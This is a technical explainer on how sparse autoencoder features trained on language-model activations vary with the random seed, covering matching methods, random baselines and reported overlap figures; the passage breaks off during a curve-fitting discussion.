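# Seed dependence of sparse autoencoder features and what a single released dictionary can support

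## What a sparse autoencoder learns and where chance enters its training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from partway through the larger network's computation and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions, chosen from the thousands it has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because many of these directions respond to something a person can name, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. Training starts from random numbers, and a second run that starts from different ones learns only some of the same directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that a second run recovered about 30% of the directions for the largest language model tested.

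### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector per token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much of the seed research, the main activation has 768 numbers. It is a running total, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream or on the output of a single block inside a layer, such as the feed-forward block (MLP).

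The obvious way to interpret a network is to take one neuron at a time, collect the texts on which it gives a high value, and look for what they have in common. This sometimes works, but often the neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it "polysemantic". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the standard explanation, which is superposition. The network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In a space of 768 dimensions, only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If each concept gets one of these nearly perpendicular directions, every neuron's axis overlaps with many concepts' directions. The survey still treats superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough dimensions for every concept. SAE research takes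 the hypothesis as a working assumption and looks for directions instead of neurons.

### The equations

In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an SAE turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and then turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

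Here $h$ has $d$ numbers and $z$ has $F$ numbers, where $F$ is the width of the SAE and usually much larger than $d$. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. The function $\sigma$ is the sparsity step, which sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction $d_i$ that the feature adds to the reconstruction, so the second equation is just a weighted sum:

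$$\hat h = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, d_i$$

A feature is the pair of an encoder row and a decoder direction (many papers say "latent"). The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors, while the larger network stays frozen, so as to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second charges for using many features, and some designs drop it.

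One of the dictionaries that Braun, Taylor and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) began with 46,080 features for activations of 768 numbers. On average, about 69 features were active at a time. About 26,000 features were still alive at the end. The others had "died", meaning that they stayed at zero over 500,000 tokens.

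Five sparsity mechanisms recur in the literature:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the original design. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty charges for the sum of the entries of $z$. This silences weak features, but it also pulls the strong ones below their proper value.
- Gated SAEs let one part of the encoder decide whether a feature is on and another part decide how strongly, so that the pressure to switch features off does less damage to those that stay on.
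- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. A value above the threshold passes unchanged and anything below it becomes zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries for each activation and zeroes the rest. It needs no sparsity penalty, though it usually comes with an extra loss term that gives dead features something to do.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, spends the same budget over a whole batch, so that complex inputs can have more active features than simple ones. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.

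Suppose two activations produce the values (5, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 0.5), and $k$ is 2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first, and 2 and 1 from the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values across both, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2.

An SAE trained with an L1 penalty could reduce that penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every entry of $z$ and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Training usually prevents this by holding each decoder direction at length one.

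### What the list might mean

SAE training doesn't specify which concepts to find. People or language models label the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate them. Researchers disagree about the status of the resulting list.

On the ambitious view, an SAE's dictionary lists the features that the network truly uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say that such a list would have to be unique (no alternative does as well), complete and atomic, and they call a list with these properties canonical. With a canonical list, one could hope to check a safety property such as "this model never lies" by going through every feature. On artificial data built from known features, SAEs have recovered those features, which gives this hope some support.

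The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither term measures what the network does with its activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore treat recovery of a true structure as a separate outcome that needs its own evidence. Leask and colleagues give an example in which optimising the loss can fail to recover that structure. A network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE may learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one may learn nine, one for each combination, because "blue square" then needs one active feature instead of two. The sparsity term favours the nine features, even though the network itself represents the original six.

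Paulo and Belrose settle on the weaker view that a dictionary is one of several "pragmatically useful decomposition[s] of activation space". Barez and colleagues recommend much the same view.

Changing the seed tests only one of the three properties, uniqueness. If a feature doesn't reappear under a new seed, the procedure has no unique answer, at least as people run it. A feature that does reappear may only reflect the loss, which biases every run toward combinations like "blue square".

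### Where chance enters

Training starts from random encoder weights. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, the decoder starts as the transpose of the encoder (the same numbers with rows and columns swapped), so one random draw sets the initial weights of both. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which has many local minima, so different initial weights can lead to a different minimum.

The order and grouping of the training data also introduce chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes a common setup in which text runs through the frozen network, the resulting activations fill a buffer, and the SAE trains on small batches drawn from that buffer, which is refilled using fresh text. Gerasimov and colleagues keep a buffer of 262,144 activations and draw 8,192 of them at random for each step. Chance therefore affects which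 activations the SAE is trained on early and which ones share a batch. Batch composition matters even more under BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest feature values across the whole batch, so the features kept for one activation depend on the other activations in the batch.

The hardware can add a little more randomness. Computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition, and a graphics processor that splits a sum among parallel threads may add the terms in a different order each time. Two runs with the same seed and data can therefore diverge. Lower-precision number formats make each rounding error larger.

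In the main studies, the seed sets only the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues used one sampling seed for all 96 SAEs in their main experiment, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same plan with ten initialisations. These designs don't remove variation from hardware rounding, and measuring it would take two runs with the same seed. The older work of Braun and colleagues used one seed to set both the starting weights and the data samples.

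A study with a fixed data order measures the effect of the starting weights, but not how much reshuffling the data would add. A group that retrains from a published recipe without the original data order changes both, so it has no reason to expect exactly the published overlap. Braun and colleagues also changed both and still found that their standard SAEs learned similar features from seed to seed, so new data samples do not necessarily reduce the agreement much. However, their SAEs used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and their comparison was lenient.

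Using the same seed across SAEs can also mislead. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection with good results, but Paulo and Belrose suspect that those results depend on the shared seed.

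When would none of this make a difference? Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about it. Take one run on a full sample of activations and another on a random fraction of it. As the sample grows, the two sets of features converge, up to a reordering, provided that:

1. both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss weights on the same population of activations;
2. the loss on the sample approaches the loss on the whole population;
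3. training gets close to the best achievable loss;
4. only one set of features achieves that best loss, apart from reorderings.

The proof is short, since two runs that approach the same optimum must approach each other. The result is more useful for working out why two runs disagree. If two SAEs saw identical data in identical order, a difference in data cannot explain their disagreement. Either training stopped short of the optimum, or several dictionaries do about equally well.

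### Why feature 512 is not feature 512

The phrase "up to a reordering" is there because the numbering of features is arbitrary. Take a trained SAE and shuffle it: permute the encoder rows and their biases, and permute the decoder columns in the same way. With $P$ as the permutation matrix, the new weights are $PW_{enc}$, $Pb_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}P^{\top}$. The feature strengths come out as $Pz$, the old values in a new order, and the reconstruction does not change at all:

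$$W_{dec}P^{\top}Pz + b_{dec} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The loss is also the same for every order, so training does not favor one over another. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 16,384 factorial equivalent orderings. The feature that ends up at position 512 depends on that position's random initial values, which change with the seed. A sentence like "feature 512 detects legal citations" therefore applies only to one particular set of weights. Comparing two dictionaries requires first matching their features.

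A feature can have the same index in two runs that share their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs of features from two SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, one trained on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. In two of the pairs, the feature has the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 possible positions, this is very unlikely to be chance, so the two runs probably began from the same weights. If they did, the paper's reproducibility figures reflect the effect of changing the amount of data while keeping the starting weights fixed.

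### The network has a seed of its own

The language model's weights were also initialized randomly, and its seed is easy to confuse with the SAE's. Changing the SAE's seed leaves the activations unchanged, so it tests whether the method gives the same result on them twice. A new seed for the language model means training another model, which produces different activations, and comparing the two tests whether they come to represent things alike. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) mainly make comparisons across different language models, but in an appendix they compare two SAEs with different seeds on a single model, Pythia-70m.

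Results from comparing SAEs across separately trained networks do not carry over to SAEs trained on one frozen network, which share its coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post by an independent researcher, took nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds and applied the SAE of one copy to the activations of the others. At most layers the explained variance (the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures) was negative, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. After McCann rotated each copy's activations to line up with the first, the same SAE reached 0.85 to 0.99. The copies apparently hold similar information in different coordinates. McCann also argues that the rotation is uniformly random, which is harder to accept. The post reports that decoder directions from different copies match closely, apparently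 before any rotation, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should have left almost no close matches.

Gerasimov and colleagues include a control that involves both the network's seed and the SAE's seed. They trained SAEs from several seeds on an untrained GPT-2, which still had its random starting weights. This network is a different object of study from a trained GPT-2, and it stays the same while the SAE seed varies.

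### Three things called replication

When someone says that an SAE finding "replicated", they may mean that another group downloaded the same dictionary and repeated the analysis. Feature 512 is then the same feature for both groups. The second group can check whether it activates on the texts originally reported, or whether removing it changes the network's output as reported. A failure points to a mistake in the analysis or an overstated label. Even if every result matches, this check doesn't show whether the feature would appear in a dictionary trained with another seed.

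Or they may mean retraining with the same recipe. The network, layer, kind of data, width, sparsity mechanism and training settings stay the same, much as in condition 1 of the theorem, and only chance differs. It helps to know whether the starting weights alone changed, as in the main studies, or the data order as well. Rerunning with the original seed checks that the code works as described, so it doesn't count as a test of seed dependence.

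The third meaning is retraining with a changed recipe, for instance at another width. Leask and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features. When they compared the two smallest, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these responds to "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). A change of width is a harder test of a feature than a new seed, but a feature's disappearance is more difficult to interpret because a new width also brings new starting weights. Separating the effect of width from that of the starting weights takes several seeds at each width.

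## How features from two dictionaries are compared

Feature numbers are arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries starts with matching their features. Researchers use different methods to match features and to summarize the result as a single figure, so an overlap of 50% means little unless the reader knows which procedure produced it.

### Cosine similarity

Nearly every method starts from the angle between decoder directions. If $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in dictionary A and $b_j$ the direction of feature $j$ in dictionary B, their cosine similarity is

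$$\cos(a_i,b_j)=\frac{a_i\cdot b_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

When both directions have length one, as they usually do after training, this is just the dot product. Computing it for every pair gives a table with one row per feature of A and one column per feature of B. Here is a made-up table for two dictionaries of three features each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
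| A2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

A1 and A2 both point in roughly the same direction as B1. A3 is a reasonable match for B3, and no feature in A is very similar to B2.

Most studies count two features as a match when the cosine between their directions is at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly loose, since it allows the directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart. The square of the cosine is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, so for two features that barely match, that share is about half (0.49).

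Some studies use the absolute cosine, which counts two exactly opposite directions as identical. This makes sense in general dictionary learning, where coefficients can be negative. In most SAEs, feature strengths can't be negative, so a feature that adds a direction is not equivalent to one that subtracts it. The signed cosine therefore fits SAEs better. Paulo and Belrose use it, as do Gerasimov and colleagues.

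### Nearest neighbour

The simplest method takes each feature of A and looks for the highest number in its row. In the example this gives 0.95, 0.80 and 0.72. All three features have a partner above 0.7, and the average is 0.82. That average is the mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses it to score learned directions against the known weights of a specially built network. For two dictionaries of width $F$ the formula is

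$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A,B)=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\max_j\,\cos(a_i,b_j)$$

The weakness is that two features can share a partner without lowering the score, as A1 and A2 do with B1 in the table. When the comparison starts from B instead, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.72, so only two of the three features have a partner and the average is 0.69. Both results therefore depend on which dictionary comes first. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, deal with this by averaging the two directions.

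Several features can share a nearest neighbour because each responds to a narrower part of what that neighbour responds to. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares a small and a large dictionary, both trained with a sparse-coding method on the image model CLIP. One feature in the small dictionary responds to golden retrievers. It corresponds to six features in the large one, for such things as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies, with cosines between 0.65 and 0.75. A cut-off of 0.7 would accept some of these six and reject others. Those accepted would all count as the same feature as the golden retriever one, even though they are narrower.

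### One-to-one matching and PW-MCC

One-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine. In the example, the three features in each dictionary can be paired in six ways. The best pairing matches A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.02. Swapping B1 and B2 lowers the total to 1.92. The best pairing has an average cosine of 0.67, and two of its three pairs are above 0.7.

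A2 has a cosine of 0.80 with B1, but B1 is already matched to a closer feature, so A2 is matched to B2, where the cosine is only 0.35. One-to-one matching pairs every feature, however poor the match, so a pairing alone is not evidence that two features correspond.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing of features without trying every possible pairing, which would be infeasible for thousands of features. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary width. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching one pair of dictionaries with 65,536 features each took a few hours on a multi-core processor. At that width, the similarity table alone has 4.3 billion entries. Finding nearest neighbours takes less computation because it requires only the largest entry in each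 row.

Song and colleagues turn the best pairing into a score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_{\pi(i)}|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. The example scores 0.67. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their directions. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average the score over all pairs.

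Song and colleagues also tested whether agreement between seeds, measured by PW-MCC, indicates that SAEs have recovered the right features. They built artificial data from known features and computed a second score between each learned dictionary and the true one. When the SAE had exactly as many features as the data, the two scores rose and fell together during training. When it had 160 features for only 80 true ones, the score against the true dictionary was 0.95, but PW-MCC was only 0.77. They explain that several learned features can be about equally good versions of one true feature, and different runs settle on different versions. Some of the gap probably also arises because the score against the true dictionary covers only the best 80 pairs, while PW-MCC averages over all 160 features, including the surplus ones. A mediocre PW-MCC therefore doesn't rule out that each run found the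 true features.

### The "shared feature" rule

Two features could add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction and still respond to different inputs, because their encoder rows differ. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They call a feature shared if

1. both matchings give it the same partner, and
2. the cosine with that partner is at least 0.7 in both.

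Suppose the encoder matching in the example produces the same three pairs, but the encoder rows of A3 and B3 have a cosine of only 0.6. Then A1 is the only shared feature, and the overlap falls from two in three to one in three.

Paulo and Belrose describe the double condition as deliberately conservative. The average cosine was 0.72 where their two matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Agreement is still much weaker evidence than a high cosine, because the best available partner may not be close. Ghosh and colleagues compared a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder matchings picked the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% met the double condition.

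### Reappearance probability

The measures so far describe two dictionaries at a time. Gerasimov and colleagues wanted a number for each individual feature, so they took one of their 96 SAEs as the anchor and compared it with the other $N=95$. For each anchor feature they counted the runs that contained a close counterpart:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left\{\max_j\,\cos\left(d_i^{(0)},d_j^{(k)}\right)\ge\theta\right\}$$

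Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of anchor feature $i$, $d_j^{(k)}$ is a direction from run $k$, and $\theta$ is 0.7. The term in braces is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\hat p_i$ estimates the chance that feature $i$ reappears in a training run with a new seed. It uses only nearest neighbours and decoder directions, so it is more lenient than the shared-feature rule.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparison runs, a stable feature has a counterpart in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most 4. Features in between get neither label.

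The average of $\hat p_i$ over all features equals the average nearest-neighbour overlap between the anchor and the other runs. In the main GPT-2 experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues report an average of about 0.75, while about 52% of features in the same dictionaries count as stable. The 0.75 average is the figure to compare with an overlap between two runs.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker definition of "stable". Its main experiments use three seeds, and a feature is stable if it has a match in both of the other two dictionaries. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would meet this definition about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), but it would almost never match in all of 95 comparisons.

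### What chance alone would give

An average cosine of 0.3 between matched features could be impressive or meaningless, depending on what two unrelated dictionaries would score.

Take two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions. Their cosine is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.036 in 768 dimensions. A nearest neighbour is the best of many tries, however. For a bell curve, the largest of $F$ draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the best cosine among $F$ random candidates is around

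$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{n}}$$

For 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.16, slightly above the true average, which is closer to 0.15. The formula depends on dictionary width only through a logarithm, so doubling the width barely changes the baseline. Using absolute cosines has the same effect as doubling the width and gives about 0.17.

The number of dimensions matters much more. One of Song and colleagues' artificial tests used only 8 dimensions and 16 true features. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and standard SAEs scored 0.63. The formula doesn't work in so few dimensions, but a rough direct calculation gives about 0.6 for two random dictionaries of that size. The TopK score is therefore far above chance, while the standard SAE score is hardly above it.

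Comparing scores with a random baseline matters most when training is short. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) compares every score with the score random dictionaries get on the same measure. It reports that when compute is limited and the SAE trains on stored activations, reconstruction can look converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Stopping when the loss flattens could therefore leave two dictionaries that reconstruct well but whose directions agree about as well as random ones. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, though agreement in what the features respond to and what they do lagged behind.

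Liu found a similar delay in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113 (*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*). Reconstruction levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but MMCS between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Liu predicted the random baseline from the statistics of the largest of many draws, to within 0.03% of measured values.

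Liu then expresses scores as multiples of that baseline, but these multiples depend too heavily on the number of dimensions to compare agreement across models. In the small transformer, which has 128 dimensions, the final MMCS of 0.73 is 2.44 times random. That puts the baseline near 0.30, so even a perfect score of 1 would be only 3.3 times random. The multiples of 4.3 to 4.7 for Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, therefore can't be taken as evidence of better agreement. Reporting the raw score and the baseline side by side is more informative, as *PhysSAE* (2026) does for SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations.

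A score above the random baseline is also not enough to show that training has found anything. Liu describes a run in which resampling, which gives dead features new weights, sharply raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10. MMCS then fell below its level in runs without resampling. If a procedure like this gives both runs similar new directions, they will agree for a while regardless of what they have learned, and a score taken then will be misleading.

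The share of features whose match exceeds a cosine threshold needs much less correction for chance. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so random directions essentially never reach it. Lim and colleagues tested this on real dictionaries by randomly rotating one of the two, which preserves the angles within that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the other. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7.

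Two SAEs trained on the same activations might learn similar directions even when the network has learned nothing, because activations are not spread evenly across directions. Comparisons with random vectors or a random rotation do not test for this. Gerasimov and colleagues' control with an untrained GPT-2 does address it, because the SAEs there also share activations and a training recipe. Across a wide range of thresholds, the share of stable features collapsed in the untrained GPT-2 but remained large in the trained one. Shared activations and a shared recipe are evidently not enough to produce the agreement seen in the trained network.

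### Which choices change the answer

The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching makes little difference in practice, although it matters a lot in the three-feature example. Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same cosine under both methods, and the share of shared features was essentially unchanged. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of features matched by each method and found an overlap of 0.978 (features matched by both methods divided by features matched by either). Cases like A1 and A2, where two features have the same nearest neighbour, are apparently rare when the two dictionaries have the same width. They may be more common when one dictionary is much wider, as with the golden retrievers.

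The threshold matters more. Ghosh and colleagues apply the shared-feature rule at three cut-offs to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens of activations from Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, and compare each with a version trained on 500 million:

| SAE type | Shared at 0.3 | Shared at 0.5 | Shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| BatchTopK | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |

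Depending on the threshold, the overlap for BatchTopK is either nearly three quarters or under a fifth. BatchTopK has more overlap than ReLU at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, but less at 0.7. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the stable share fell for every SAE type as the threshold rose, but the types stayed in the same order. Ghosh and colleagues vary the amount of data rather than the seed, so their table doesn't directly contradict this result, but it does show that a ranking at one threshold need not hold at another.

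How much the threshold matters depends on where the cosines lie. In Paulo and Belrose's main comparison, they form two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of poor matches, so a threshold between the clusters can move a little without changing the count much. In the BatchTopK row above, more than half of all features meet the rule at 0.3 but fail it at 0.7, so any threshold in that range divides features that differ only by degree. Readers can tell which case applies if a study reports the share at several thresholds or plots the whole distribution.

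Lim and colleagues offer the best evidence that feature pairs above the 0.7 threshold correspond. For the stable features of SAEs trained on Pythia-70m, they measured how closely each feature's activation correlated, token by token, with that of its best match in another run. The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second-best, so the best match isn't just some nearby direction. This supports counting pairs above 0.7 as matches, but it doesn't show how many pairs below 0.7 also respond to the same things.

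Written labels for matched features are weaker evidence. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, with an alignment between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature's label is about medical topics and the second's is about mathematical expressions and code. In another, with an alignment above 0.8, both labels are about comparative adjectives and adverbs and are nearly identical. Paulo and Belrose give similar examples, but below 0.7 they deliberately chose pairs in which the first feature had a good explanation and the second a bad one. These examples illustrate what a mismatch looks like but can't establish how often one occurs at a given cosine.

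Even with the threshold fixed, one pair of dictionaries can have a higher average cosine than another but a smaller share of features above the threshold. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and report both measures, along with the shared-feature rule. "Tied start" in the table means the decoder began as the transpose of the encoder and its directions kept length one. The penalty is an extra loss term on the size of the weights.

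| Training set-up | Mean maximum cosine | Nearest neighbour above 0.7 | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate start, L2 penalty | 0.51 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Tied start, L2 penalty | 0.39 | 42.9% | 12.5% |
| Tied start, no penalty | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |

The first set-up has the highest average and by far the fewest close neighbours. Both can be true because the average doesn't show how the cosines are spread. If 43% of features had a cosine of 0.8 and the rest 0.08, the average would be 0.39. If nearly all of them had a cosine near 0.5, the average would be higher, but almost none would have a close neighbour. A PW-MCC of 0.5 therefore can't be read as half the features reappearing in the second dictionary.

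In the last row, nearly half of the features have a close neighbour among the other run's decoder directions, but under 2% also meet the encoder and one-to-one matching requirements. Most of this drop probably comes from the encoder requirement, since the choice of matching alone made little difference in the other studies. A figure based only on decoder directions, such as a reappearance probability, may therefore be much higher than a count of shared features from the same dictionaries.

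The last choice is which features to count. Dead features usually have no real counterpart, so including them lowers the overlap. In the second row of the table, 12.5% of all features are shared, compared with 22.5% of live features. In one of Lim and colleagues' settings, where only 21% of features were live, 3.4% of all features were stable, compared with about 16% of live features. Studies also define "live" differently. Lim and colleagues count a feature as live if it activates at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens. Jedryszek and Crook instead require a cosine above 0.1 between the feature's encoder row and its decoder direction, which a feature that never activates could still have.

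## How much of a dictionary returns under a new seed

### The early reports of near-complete overlap

The little evidence available in 2024 suggested that SAEs trained with different seeds learn nearly the same features. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using two seeds, and compared each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other run. They concluded that both runs had learned similar features, but they show the cosine similarities as a histogram and give no percentage. Leask and colleagues, who also used an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small, found that 94% of features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in another SAE of the same width. In their appendix, they describe these SAEs only as the same size and don't mention seeds, but Paulo and Belrose treat the figure as a result about seeds. They summarise the two papers together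 as finding that over 90% of features were shared.

Braun and colleagues also trained "end-to-end" SAEs, which learn to preserve the language model's final predictions instead of rebuilding the activation. The features of these SAEs, however, differed a great deal between seeds. Braun and colleagues took this to mean that many different sets of features can produce the same predictions. When they also trained the SAEs to keep the activations at later layers close to the originals, SAEs from the two seeds again learned similar features.

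Paulo and Belrose later found much less overlap. They suggest that the early figures were so high because the older dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Size is a doubtful explanation, since Braun and colleagues' dictionary had about 26,000 live features, not far below the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, and Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 98,304. The difference in activation and penalty is better supported. Gerasimov and colleagues tested an L1 SAE on GPT-2 against many other seeds and found 81% of its features stable and only 0.3% unstable. The early reports were probably right about the SAEs they tested, but it was a mistake to expect the same of other designs.

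### Two runs on Pythia and Llama

Paulo and Belrose released their paper in January 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published it in 2026. Their main experiment uses Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of its sixth MLP, using the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. Each step used 32 sequences of 2,049 tokens, for roughly 122,000 steps in total. They kept the data order fixed, so only the starting weights differed between runs.

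The first two SAEs shared 42% of their features, or about 13,800 of 32,768. The matched pairs fell into two clusters. In the high-cosine cluster, the two features in a pair usually responded to similar contexts and had similar explanations, while in the low-cosine cluster they were usually unrelated. Most features that failed to return were therefore absent from the other dictionary, not just slightly rotated. Some of these missing features were still easy to interpret.

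For Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the output of an MLP, and only 30% of features were shared. They conclude that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale". The comparison between Pythia and Llama alone can't establish this, because the model, the number of dimensions, the width and the training text all changed together. The number of shared features rose from about 13,800 in Pythia to about 39,000 in Llama, even though their share of the dictionary fell.

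Testing even wider dictionaries was impractical. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported that matching two dictionaries of 131,000 features took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory.

### The earlier figure of 53%

That detail comes from a post on EleutherAI's blog that preceded the paper and gave the overlap on Pythia as 53%, not 42%. Both describe the same set-up: the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, 32,768 features, 8 billion tokens and a fixed data order. Neither explains the change.

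The post's definition leaves out the paper's condition that the encoder and decoder matchings must pick the same partner, but this difference can't account for a gap of 11 percentage points. The post says the 0.7 threshold already excludes over 99% of the features for which the matchings disagree. Even if they disagreed about every feature in the dictionary, fewer than 1% would pass the threshold and fail the condition.

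The paper and the post may have compared different pairs of SAEs, but both give the same average cosines for features on which the matchings agree and for those on which they don't, which suggests that the pair was the same. The threshold may instead have been applied differently, though this is a guess. The post's charts use the average of the encoder and decoder cosines, and one caption treats every feature whose average is below 0.7 as unshared. If the 53% came from that average, a feature with cosines of 0.82 and 0.62 would have counted as shared, whereas the paper's rule rejects it. The paper's 42% is the better figure to cite because the paper states its rule in full and the code and trained SAEs are public.

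### Nine runs

With only two runs, we can't tell whether a feature without a partner is unique to its run or would have a partner in other runs. Paulo and Belrose remark in the January 2025 version of their paper that close to 60% of features could be seed dependent, a figure that comes from the 58% that had no partner in one other run.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs with new seeds, for a total of nine, and matched all 36 pairs. They then took every group of two to nine SAEs, treated each member in turn as the base, and counted the base features that had no match in the rest of the group. With all nine SAEs, about 35% of features still appeared in only one run.

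If every feature had the same 42% chance of being shared with any other run, about 1.3% of features (0.58 to the eighth power) would be missing from all eight. The actual share, 35%, is more than 25 times higher, so features must differ widely in how likely they are to return. If the other pairs of runs resemble the first, the 65% of features that returned at least once did so in about five of the eight other runs on average (8 × 0.42 / 0.65).

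The blog post shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Adding a third SAE reduced the share of features without any partner from 47% to 35%. Had the second and third SAEs been independent chances for each feature, it would have fallen to 22%. (That this 35% equals the paper's nine-run figure is a coincidence, since the post started from a higher overlap.)

Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the share of features found only in the base SAE, as a function of the number of SAEs $k$. A power law with an added constant, which has the form

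$$u(k) = a\,k^{-b} + c$$

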